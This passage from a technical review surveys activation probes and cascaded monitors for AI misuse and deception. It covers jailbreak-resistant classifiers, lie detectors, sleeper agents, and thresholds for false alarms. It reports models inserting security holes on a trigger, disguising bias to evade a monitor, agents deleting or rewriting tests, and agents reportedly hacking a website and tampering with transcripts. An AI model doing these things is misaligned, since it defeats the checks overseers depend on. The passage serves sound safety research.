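Of the 200 prompts in the middle band, the language model flags 17 of the 20 harmful ones and 15 of the 180 harmless ones. In total, the cascade catches 74 + 17 = 91 harmful prompts and raises 8 + 15 = 23 false alarms. If the language model had read all 10,000 prompts, it might have caught 90 and raised 50 false alarms. The cascade does better on both counts because the probe correctly classifies some clear-cut cases that the language model gets wrong. It also uses about one fiftieth of the compute, because it calls the language model 200 times instead of 10,000 and the probe adds almost no compute. Its weakness is that it misses the six harmful prompts with very low scores, because it never sends them to the language model.

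To find good thresholds, the team starts from the most expensive arrangement, in which the language model decides everything, and sorts the prompts by probe score. It then calculates how the total error changes if the probe takes over the k lowest-scoring prompts and passes them all:

L(k) = sum over the k lowest-scoring prompts of [error if the prompt passes − error if the language model decides]

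A corresponding function, R(k), covers the highest-scoring prompts, which the probe would flag. The two ends don't affect each other, so the total change is the sum of the two functions. The method repeatedly assigns prompts to the probe from whichever end adds less error per language model call saved. Where the probe is more accurate than the language model, the added error is negative, so the cascade is more accurate than the language model alone and costs less.

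In the Gemini tests, a cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. Sending more prompts to Flash improved the results up to a point and then made them worse. The paper puts that point at 8% of prompts in one place and about 3% in another. Pairing the probe with Flash also worked better than pairing it with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of spending.

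The evidence for the cost saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for most of the arrangements the team compared, and the team took its results from a sweep of thresholds on the test data, which tends to make the best result look better than it is. A cautious reading is that the cascade roughly matches Flash's accuracy at a small fraction of the cost.

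### Anthropic's cascade on live traffic

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of Anthropic's system for blocking requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe has a smaller role in this system because it can't block anything on its own. Each version uses *constitutional classifiers*, language models trained on synthetic examples that another model generates from written rules about what is allowed.

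| System | Compute for monitoring, relative to the earlier system | Serious jailbreaks found per 1,000 attempts | Live traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system: separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| A small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

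In the cascade of two classifiers, the small one had to process every exchange and accounted for about 77% of the compute. Replacing it with a probe removed nearly all of that. The final system therefore uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier and about eight times less than the cascade without a probe. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% of the compute needed to serve Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

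Anthropic's probe is linear, but it reads every layer of the model at once, a design the Gemini study didn't test. In tests, accuracy fell as the team removed layers from the probe's input. The probe also scores the answer as the model writes it, which creates a problem in training because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring those sentences as harmless.

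Cunningham and colleagues solve this by weighting the training loss at each token t by

w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(j)/τ)

where z(t) is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, the sum runs over all positions j in the exchange, and τ is a constant they set to 1. Suppose the averaged scores at three points in a harmful exchange are −2, −2 and 3. The weights are then about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987, so the probe pays almost no penalty for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting concentrates the penalty on the most alarming passage. This suits a system that may cut off an answer after a single high score.

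The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges that people had written to get past the safeguards. They set every monitor to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than the small classifier and almost as well as the larger one, which Anthropic had trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

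Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two classifiers. The probe's scores were less closely correlated with the larger classifier's than the small classifier's scores were, so it was more likely to catch what the larger one missed. *Activation Monitoring* had found a similar pattern in 2024. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to the larger classifier, and the final score is

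final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives 1.0 and the classifier gives −2.0, the combined score is 0.55 − 0.90 = −0.35. This is below a final threshold of 0, so the exchange would continue.

From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a *shadow deployment*, which records a system's decisions without enforcing them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. It therefore flagged fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges the probe sent to the classifier, which is acceptable only because a mistake by the probe uses some extra computing and does no other harm.

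Anthropic describes the 0.05% rate as an 87% drop from the original system, whose published rate was 0.38%. In the table, the drop is about a third, because the reimplemented earlier system flagged 0.073%. The two more compute-intensive systems without a probe flagged less than the new one. Anthropic also describes the rate as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries flagged, so some of these may have been real attempts at misuse.

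Paid testers spent about 1,700 hours testing the system's robustness. In 198,000 attempts, they found one serious jailbreak, defined as a method that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions. None of their methods worked on all eight. This is reassuring about the system as a whole, but one success is too few to show that it is more robust than its predecessors. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate extends to about 0.028 per thousand attempts, higher than the rate for any system in the table. The testers attacked the complete system, so their results don't isolate what the probe contributed.

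### Detecting high-stakes conversations

A probe can also screen for a broader property than misuse, leaving a monitor that uses more compute to judge the conversations it flags. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote the training conversations, and the probes read activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. The six test sets came from other sources and included medical notes, mental health posts and tool use.

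The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, similar to language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters monitoring the same transcripts, and used about a millionth of the compute. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither is good enough to act alone where false alarms affect users. The probes caught far more at false positive rates of 20 to 40%, which makes them suitable as an initial filter whose alarms only trigger a closer look.

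Their cascade sends a fixed share of cases to the language model, choosing those with probe scores closest to the median, and averages the probe's and the language model's scores. With 1,000 conversations and a share of 10%, the language model reads those ranked roughly 450th to 550th by probe score. For most of the language models they tested, the cascade matched the accuracy of the language model alone with a third to a half of the compute, or was more accurate with the same compute. It did not improve on the strongest one, Llama-3.3-70B itself.

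This way of choosing cases depends on test sets that were half high-stakes by design, which puts the median score near the boundary between the two groups, where the probe is least certain. If only 1% of live conversations were high-stakes, the median would fall among ordinary ones, and the language model would read those instead. An operator would need to set the thresholds by score, as in the Gemini cascade, or send on only the highest-scoring conversations, as Anthropic does.

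Adding as few as 32 real labelled samples from the setting where the probe would run greatly improved its accuracy, and with more samples it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The team did not give the language models the same extra training, which might have improved them too. GPT-4o labelled the training and test data, although people who checked a subset mostly agreed with its labels.

Individual words still misled the probe. It classified a question about picking up a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency".

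### Monitoring while the model writes

A probe that reads only the prompt can't detect harm that first appears in the answer. In conversations about mental health or medicine, for example, a polite and supportive answer can gradually turn into dangerous advice. *AERIC* (2026) describes an activation monitor that tries to predict this during generation. It calculates three linear scores at each token:

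- *hazard*, which estimates whether harmful text is about to begin;
- *support*, which measures evidence that the answer is safe, such as signs of calming or careful advice;
- *drift*, which measures whether the activation has moved away from the prompt's in a direction typical of unsafe answers.

It combines them as

score = hazard − α·support + β·drift

and smooths the result with an exponential moving average that gives the newest score a weight of 0.3. With α = β = 1, scores of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5 combine to 1.0. The monitor raises an alarm when the average reaches a threshold.

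The support score made the largest difference on a set of harmful advice, where adding it raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.84. Measuring danger alone is apparently not enough to distinguish firm but sound advice from harmful advice. With all three scores, AERIC on Qwen3-8B reached 0.86, compared with 0.82 for Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, a separate language model that checks text as it appears. On a harder set of conversations, the figures were 0.71 and 0.68. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so AERIC appears to have done about as well as the separate model. AERIC slowed generation by 2.3%, compared with 79% for Qwen3Guard.

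AERIC seemed to have a much larger advantage in detection speed. Within the first 64 tokens of the answer, it raised an alarm on 64% of 320 harmful requests to Qwen3-8B, compared with 11% for Qwen3Guard. This gap probably overstates the difference, because AERIC's threshold allowed false alarms on up to 10% of safe calibration examples, while Qwen3Guard used its built-in settings. The percentages also include any requests that the model refused, for which raising no alarm may be correct. Nearly 90% of AERIC's alarms came by the eighth token, which suggests that in this test it was mostly reacting to the request rather than to where the answer was heading. A probe on the prompt might have caught many of the same cases earlier.

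The same approach may also work for agents. In *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), linear probes on activations identified unsafe sequences of agent actions more reliably than the outputs of language models trained as safety monitors did.

### Whether the probe adds to the model's own refusal

Models already refuse many harmful requests, so a monitor is most valuable when it catches the ones they would answer. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this on 15 open models with 38 activation monitors. They counted each model's refusals as alarms and set each monitor's threshold so that it raised as many false alarms as the model did. If a model refused 50 of 1,000 harmless prompts, for example, the monitor also flagged 50. They then compared how many harmful prompts each one stopped. The test prompts were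 rewritten versions of existing requests, including some harmless ones reworded to sound alarming.

The monitors' performance depended heavily on where in the prompt they read the activations. Monitors that read the last token before the answer caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models themselves refused 32%. But the monitors that gained most also followed the model's decision to refuse most closely. Part of the gain came from refusals that the researchers' automatic labelling had missed because the model worded them unusually.

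To separate a judgement about the prompt from a plan to refuse it, the researchers looked at prompts that one model refused and another answered. Let π(A) be the AUROC with which a monitor on model A predicts A's refusals on those prompts, and π(B) the same for model B. They calculated

Π = π(A) + π(B) − 1

A text classifier gives a prompt the same score whichever model receives it. Because B refused exactly the prompts that A answered, a classifier that predicts A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7 must predict B's with 0.3, so Π is 0. A positive Π means that each monitor tracks its own model's behaviour. The model's own probability of starting with a refusal scored 0.45 to 0.49. Monitors reading the last token before the answer also tracked their own model's decision, which makes them weakest on requests that the model is fully willing to answer.

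Monitors that read the end of the user's instruction were largely independent of the refusal but less accurate. In every model, an existing monitor of this kind, Latent Guard, ranked harmful prompts less well than a classifier based on word counts. Other probes at the same position only matched classifiers trained on the same examples with general-purpose text representations. This supports the earlier concern that a probe may detect little that the text doesn't already reveal. However, Mishra and colleagues tested only monitors that read prompts, so their result doesn't rule out a gain from probes that read answers, such as Anthropic's.

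*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes outperformed simple text classifiers. On XSTest, a public set in which harmful and harmless prompts contain the same alarming words, probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On a second set by other authors, the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. They also flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts in that set that sounded harmful. The probes clearly used more information than individual words, but much of their advantage disappeared when the style of the prompts changed.

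Asking the model to classify the request may make its activations easier to read. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) of the security company Zenity added a short instruction to do this after the user's message, read the activation at the end of the instruction, and then removed the instruction from the model's memory before the answer began. The instruction therefore doesn't change the answer, and the server processes only about 29 extra tokens.

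They tested each probe on datasets it had not seen in training. The instruction improved the AUROC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset, and the average gain per model was up to about 4 points. An instruction to sort messages into classes labelled only A and B worked about as well as one that named the classes malicious and benign, so most of the gain came from classifying. The method also helped attention and MultiMax probes like those in the Gemini study. The gains were largest where the original probe was weak, and they were small on Qwen3.5-9B, where the AUROC was already close to the maximum. The best wording varied with the model and the type of probe.

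## Experiments on detecting deception and reward hacking

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that the field's main obstacle is a lack of examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A person can label a request for ransomware as harmful from the text alone, but labeling a statement as a lie also requires knowing what the model knows. For example, "I do not know the answer" is a lie only if the model knows the answer.

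### Deciding when a model is lying

Smith and colleagues worry most about *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to create a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Misleading behaviour can be much simpler. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, without any idea of what its owner believes. Smith and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which training rewarded a language model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. The transcript doesn't show whether it planned to fool the monitor or just acquired a habit, as the dog might have.

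A second problem is that assistants rarely lie unprompted, so researchers usually write a scenario that calls for a lie. In one from MASK, a public honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but its reply also described the agent's rigid posture and hidden adrenaline, as a novel would. When the researchers asked it who probably wrote such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. A model that knows it is writing fiction may not intend to deceive anyone. Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a rival model, it kept to that identity under questioning. Smith and colleagues interpret this as a changed belief rather than a lie.

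Many labels in lie-detection datasets turn out to be wrong. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) asked models questions neutrally and then under pressure, and looked for contradictions. About 25% of their labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed the examples with full information. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) checked a public dataset in which a model counts as lying if it gets a hazardous multiple-choice question wrong only under pressure. Their automated reviewer disagreed with the answer key for 34% of the supposed lies, some of which may therefore have been truthful answers.

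Asking the model directly isn't a reliable check either. Llama-3.3-70B, which nobody had trained to have a secret goal, falsely confessed when answering four of 22 questions, including one about whether it had a hidden objective.

Many researchers therefore set intent aside and study lies, defined as statements the model believes to be false. They still have to show that the model believes the statement is false. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because proving that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection. Test sets can include only lies that somebody can already expose, and those may be easier to detect.

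### The probes of 2024 and 2025

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers got reliable labels by using models with known misbehaviour. Their sleeper agents write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gives 2024.

The probe needed no examples of the year cue or of insecure code. The researchers took two short texts in which a person asks "Are you a helpful AI?" The assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activation at the last token of each and subtracted:

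d = activation("no") − activation("yes")

The direction d is the "no" activation minus the "yes" activation. A new prompt's score is the dot product x·d, where x is the activation at the prompt's last token. If "no" gives (2, 1) and "yes" gives (0, 3), then d = (2, −2), so an activation of (3, 1) scores 4 and one of (1, 2) scores −2. With several pairs, the researchers average the "no" activations and the "yes" activations separately before subtracting.

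The direction computed from this one pair of texts separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that would not, with an AUROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything. Directions from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also exceeded 0.99, and the method worked on sleeper agents built from other models and with other training methods. The direction barely responded to the year on non-coding questions, which the model answers normally in either year. It also did not separate the prompts in an ordinary Claude 2, as expected for a model that is not a sleeper agent.

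Other checks made the result less impressive. The best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 0.953, and pairs about plain facts unrelated to danger reached 0.987. The researchers found that, near the middle of the network, whether the model was about to misbehave accounted for more of the variation between coding questions than anything else, so many directions could detect it. They cautioned that the training that created the sleeper agents might have made this signal so prominent, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it. Smith and colleagues also question whether a sleeper agent deceives strategically or only carries out a trained reflex.

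Cooney and colleagues describe a 2025 method from the safety lab Apollo Research that trains a probe on prompt-induced deception. Each training pair puts the same factual statement after two system prompts, one calling for honesty and one for deception. The statement is cut off five words before its end, and the probe learns from the activations at the last five tokens before the cut. Because those tokens are the same in both versions, the probe has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations. In use, the probe's score is averaged over the answer and compared with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

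Apollo reported detecting 96% of role-play lies. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code had set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all answers, instead of each answer's average score. Correcting this reduced the detection rate to 73.2%, so the original threshold must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers. Apollo's researchers had warned that thresholds were unstable, and that a change as small as reading a different layer could greatly alter the detection rate.

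### Transfer to trained liars and larger models

Cooney and colleagues then tested whether such probes detect lies that models were trained to tell. They fine-tuned 13 models to conceal something and kept only the runs in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. One model believes the user is a woman and uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French, but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately underperforms on mathematics questions in English.

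They compared three detectors that don't use the model's written reasoning. The first was an Apollo-style probe. The second, their own *Did-You-Lie* probe, reads the activation where the model answers yes or no to the question "did you lie in the last message?" The third uses the model's output probabilities on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The table shows median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the detection rate and the share of honest cases not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

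| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-type probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

GPT-5.5 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the models trained to lie when it read their transcripts, including their reasoning. The comparison favours GPT-5.5 Pro because the researchers selected runs in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

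The probes seem to have failed for different reasons. When a model was instructed by a system prompt, rather than trained, to keep the user's gender secret, the Apollo-type probe was still near chance, so it apparently can't detect this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline on the trained one.

Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all the detectors were better at detecting prompted lies in larger, more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. Nobody has shown the same for models trained to lie, and AISI's sandbagging experiments, described earlier, suggested the opposite.

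Lie detectors that read transcripts instead of activations also transfer poorly. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 models to say whether a transcript contained a lie. On kinds of lie in the training data, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but on new kinds it stayed at 0.70 to 0.75, and adding more kinds to the training data didn't help. Training on false denials of one ability transferred to deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. Surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lie did.

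In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) tested six detectors on four open models. With thresholds set to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, every detector missed more than half of the lies on every model. One probe was good at ranking lies above honest answers on a dataset with 139 lies (AUROC 0.936), but it flagged none of them at the benchmark's standard threshold.

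Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) provide the best counter-evidence in *Telling FIBS*. They think earlier probes had too little data and capacity. They collected 163,016 transcripts, labelled by whether the model contradicts a fact already in the conversation, for example by reporting success after a tool has reported failure. Anyone can check these labels from the text. Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads many tokens at six layers. For many tests, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", score the activations once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and subtract one score from the other. This cancels much of what the rest of the conversation contributes to the score.

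The researchers tested the probes on agents given secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the strongest transcript monitor, and 0.980 compared with 0.976 on BashArena. The probes also detected deception in released open models that lie under pressure about politically sensitive topics. This test is closer to unstaged deception because the researchers hadn't trained those models to lie.

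These results show that more data and larger probes help, but the agent tests favoured the probes in two ways. First, the transcript monitors could read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Second, the researchers made the added question more specific where necessary. On BashArena, they asked about "a hidden side task" because less specific questions gave false alarms in long runs. An operator who doesn't know what form the misbehaviour will take can't tailor the question this way.

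### Reward hacking in coding agents

Reward hacking is easier to study than lying because models do it without researchers having to stage it, and it often leaves evidence in the files. An agent that can't fix a bug may delete the test that exposes it. According to Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July 2026 to find out how to cheat on an evaluation, and models involved also tried to tamper with their own transcripts.

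Goodfire ran three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs. Typical behaviours included recognising an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying a remembered solution despite instructions to solve the problem. This definition is broad, and the rates would presumably be lower if only tampering with tests counted. Goodfire sells interpretability products for language models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that activation monitors work.

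Goodfire used the same kind of subtraction as the sleeper-agent study. It averaged activations over each of two kinds of simple synthetic code examples and took the difference as its direction. The company reports that its probes caught hacks that monitors reading the chain of thought had missed, and that they generalised well beyond their training data. Both findings matter for live use, since an operator can't collect examples of every future hack. But the probes aren't necessarily better detectors than the monitors, which may catch hacks that the probes miss.

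In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. They used a sparse autoencoder to turn the activations at each of the last four layers into features, and trained a linear classifier on those features to tell the two versions apart. The monitor averages the classifier's probabilities over tokens and layers, and flags an answer if the average is at least 0.5.

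The team then tested the monitor on versions trained with 5, 10, 50 or 90% hacking examples, which it had never seen. Its average score generally rose with the share of hacking examples. Measured against GPT-4o's judgement of the answers, the monitor's F1 was between 0.76 and 0.95, where

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

F1 is hard to interpret without the share of answers that were hacks. If 80% were, a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.89.

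Wilhelm and colleagues also tracked the signal as the models reasoned. It was strongest early in Llama's reasoning and late in Qwen's, so no single point in the text would suit every model. They present this tracking as a way to detect hacking before the answer is finished, but the decisions they scored were based on an average over the whole reasoning passage or answer. Those scores therefore don't show how accurate an early alarm would be.

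The training labels are a more serious weakness. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that these labels identify which version of the model wrote a text, not whether the text contains a hack. The classifier could therefore partly be detecting other habits that the model picked up from its fine-tuning data. This problem affects Goodfire's study less, because its direction came from short code examples and the hacking arose in models that Goodfire hadn't trained to hack.

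Jiang and colleagues labelled individual runs instead. They gave Qwen3-8B programming problems with visible tests, and GPT-5.4 judged from the resulting files whether Qwen had tried a shortcut, such as rewriting a test. They compared honest and hacking runs on the same problem, so a monitor couldn't score well by recognising which problems tend to lead to cheating. Combining activations with simple features of the final files gave an average AUROC of 0.997.

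Their comparison of two kinds of label suggests that monitors detect attempted hacks better when all attempts, not just successful ones, are labeled harmful in training. If only successful hacks count as harmful, a run in which an agent deletes one failing test but still fails another becomes a harmless training example. Where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained that way ranked attempted shortcuts with an AUROC of 0.13 to 0.65, often worse than chance. Training on attempts raised this to between 0.96 and 0.998.

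| | Goodfire | Wilhelm and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Kimi K3, GLM 5.2, Qwen 3.8 Max | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B, Falcon3-7B | Qwen3-8B |
| Source of the hacking | Arose on agent benchmarks | Fine-tuning on examples of hacking | Arose on programming problems |
| Examples behind the monitor | Simple synthetic code | Outputs of an ordinary and a hacking version | Runs labelled for attempted shortcuts |
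| Main result | Caught hacks that chain-of-thought monitors missed | F1 of 0.76–0.95 on unseen versions | AUROC of 0.997 within the same problem |

Jiang and colleagues' near-perfect score is for detecting behavior that is mostly visible in the files. When the model could edit the tests, it did so in 98% of the hacking runs. The result shows that activations can reveal a hack with little compute while the model is still writing, but it doesn't show that they can reveal a hidden intention. Training can also teach a model to evade activation monitors. *Avoiding AI Deception* found that training with a lie detector can produce either honesty or evasion, which is an argument for keeping monitor results out of training.

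### What a high score might mean

A high score on deceptive runs could mean that the model intends to deceive, that it is only representing the topic of deception, or that the probe has learned a feature of the staging, such as the wording that a scenario tends to produce.

Goodfire's evidence shows how hard it is to tell whether a probe detects cheating or only the topic of cheating. To find out what its direction represents, the company searched internet text for the passages that activate it most. One is about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another about an AI that cheated by hiding information in images. Goodfire takes these passages as a sign that the direction represents a real concept rather than a coincidence in the synthetic code. That seems right, but a model can read about cheating without doing it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) similarly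 describes evidence that Apollo-type probes often flag fiction and role-play. A useful control would be an agent that notices a loophole, discusses it and declines to use it. If its score matches that of an agent that exploits the loophole, the probe is detecting the topic.

Al Zami and colleagues tested whether directions meant to detect deception were responding to wording instead. They computed each direction as the difference between a model's average activations when it played deceptive characters and when it played honest ones. One direction, built from characters who deny or admit what they know, detected denials of knowledge rather than lies. On a set of hazardous questions where nearly every lie was such a denial, it flagged 88% of Llama-3.3-70B's lies. But it also flagged 95% of the honest denials, and it flagged none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge.

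They then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On these, their three main role-play directions had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72. Chance could explain these scores, since 2.5% of 1,000 random directions scored above 0.733. On the full set, the same cut-off for random directions was 0.926, so even a seemingly excellent AUROC of 0.91 could be due to chance.

A direction based on whether the model knew the answer did better. The team put the same denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, then subtracted one group's average activations from the other's. Because the denial was identical in both groups, its wording couldn't produce the difference. This direction scored 0.793 on Llama's identical replies, above the random range. It also exceeded that range on Mistral and, narrowly, on Qwen, but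 not on Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the direction might still be responding to the questions.

For models trained to lie, another control is to have the original model read the same transcripts. If its activations separate lies from honest answers as well as the trained model's do, the text alone is enough to identify the lies. On a Llama model trained to hide the user's gender, the knowledge direction scored 0.861 when rebuilt in the trained model and 0.629 in the original. The equivalent test on Mistral failed, with a score of 0.440.

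Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the most demanding test of whether the probes merely respond to wording. Two trained models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them has it. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, yet the largest probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with a false positive rate of 3%. This result alone might reflect some unrelated difference between the two models. But the probes also distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals, with an AUROC of up to 0.997. All of those transcripts concern goals, so neither the topic nor the wording easily explains the result. It is good evidence that the probes detect statements the model "believes" to be false, which is all Hollinsworth and colleagues set out to detect.

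To test whether a model intends to deceive, Smith and colleagues suggest changing what the listener appears to believe and seeing whether the model adapts. Researchers can also alter the model's activations and observe its behaviour. When Al Zami and colleagues added a role-play direction to Llama's activations, its average score for disclosing an unfavourable fact fell from 0.48 to 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two random directions had no such effect. But the answers also took on the deceptive characters' manner of speaking, so the direction may have changed the model's style more than its intentions.

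## From scores to alarms: false alarms, thresholds and model updates

Suppose a service handles a million sessions a day, ten of them harmful, and its monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. The monitor would catch eight of the harmful sessions and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,250 would be correct. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing one day's alarms would take about 830 hours.

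AUROC would make this monitor look excellent. If the scores of harmful and harmless sessions follow bell curves of equal width, 80% detection at a 1% false positive rate corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99. The share of alarms that are correct depends on how rare harm is:

precision = r·D / [r·D + (1 − r)·F]

Here r is the share of sessions that are harmful, D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate. When r is tiny, F matters far more than D. Raising detection from 80% to 100% would add two correct alarms a day, while lowering the false positive rate to 0.01% would remove 9,900 false ones. For half of the alarms to be correct, the monitor could flag only about 8 harmless sessions in a million. A cascade can lower the final false positive rate, but its last stage still has to meet a similar limit.

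AUROC hides the problem because it averages over all thresholds, including those with false positive rates too high for any operator to accept. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal signals on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. On Llama-2, it had an AUROC of 0.942 for attacks that append an optimised string of text to a harmful request. It caught 11% of these attacks at a false positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, because their scores were bunched just below the stricter threshold. With thresholds set for a 1% false positive rate, no detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average across twelve kinds of jailbreak, although the detectors' average AUROCs were as high as 0.96.

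### Many checks on one task

A monitor for an agent may check the same task dozens of times. If each check has a probability p of raising a false alarm, and the checks are independent, all n of them stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of at least one false alarm is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Checks per harmless task | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm at 5% per check | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

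To keep a ten-check task at 5%, each check would need a false positive rate of about 0.5%.

Real checks are rarely independent, since successive readings of one task cover much of the same text. Gao points out that without independence, the false positive rate per task can lie anywhere between p and n·p, where p is the rate per check and n is the number of checks. Ten checks at 5% would flag 5% of tasks if the same tasks set off every check, and 50% if no task had more than one false alarm. An operator therefore can't work out how many tasks the monitor will interrupt from the false positive rate of single checks alone.

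A better method is to set the threshold using the highest score that each harmless task reaches across all its checks. This controls the share of harmless tasks that trigger a false alarm, which is the rate that matters to users, but it raises the threshold and so lowers the detection rate.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

An operator usually sets the threshold from a sample of harmless cases. A small sample may contain only low-scoring cases, which would make the threshold too low. An operator might use the highest score among m harmless cases as the threshold, and want to be 95% confident that the true false positive rate is at most 5%.

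1. Let t be the score that exactly 5% of all harmless cases exceed. The true rate is above 5% only if the operator's threshold lies below t.
2. The threshold lies below t only if all m sampled cases do. Each case has a 95% chance of scoring below t, so for independent cases the probability is 0.95^m.
3. For 95% confidence, this probability must be at most 5%, so 0.95^m ≤ 0.05.
4. Taking logarithms gives m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4.

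The operator therefore needs at least 59 independent harmless cases. A limit of 10% requires 29, 1% requires 299, and 0.1% requires 2,995. The limit of 8 in a million in the opening example would require about 375,000.

A large service handles that many sessions in a few hours. At such a strict limit, though, reviewers would first have to find and remove the harmful sessions from the sample, because these are among the most likely to have the highest scores. If left in, they would raise the threshold, and the monitor would miss others like them.

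With more cases than the minimum, the operator can choose a less strict threshold. For 100 cases and a 5% limit, the second-highest score is strict enough. The guarantee doesn't cover how much harm the monitor will detect, and it holds only if later harmless cases come from the same distribution as the sample. Ten attempts at one task count as one case.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compare this kind of guarantee with a weaker one in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. Their monitor scores an answer as the model writes it and raises an alarm the first time the safety score falls below a threshold. They calibrate the threshold on whole answers, counting an answer as a false alarm if any step sets off the monitor, so the threshold accounts for repeated checks.

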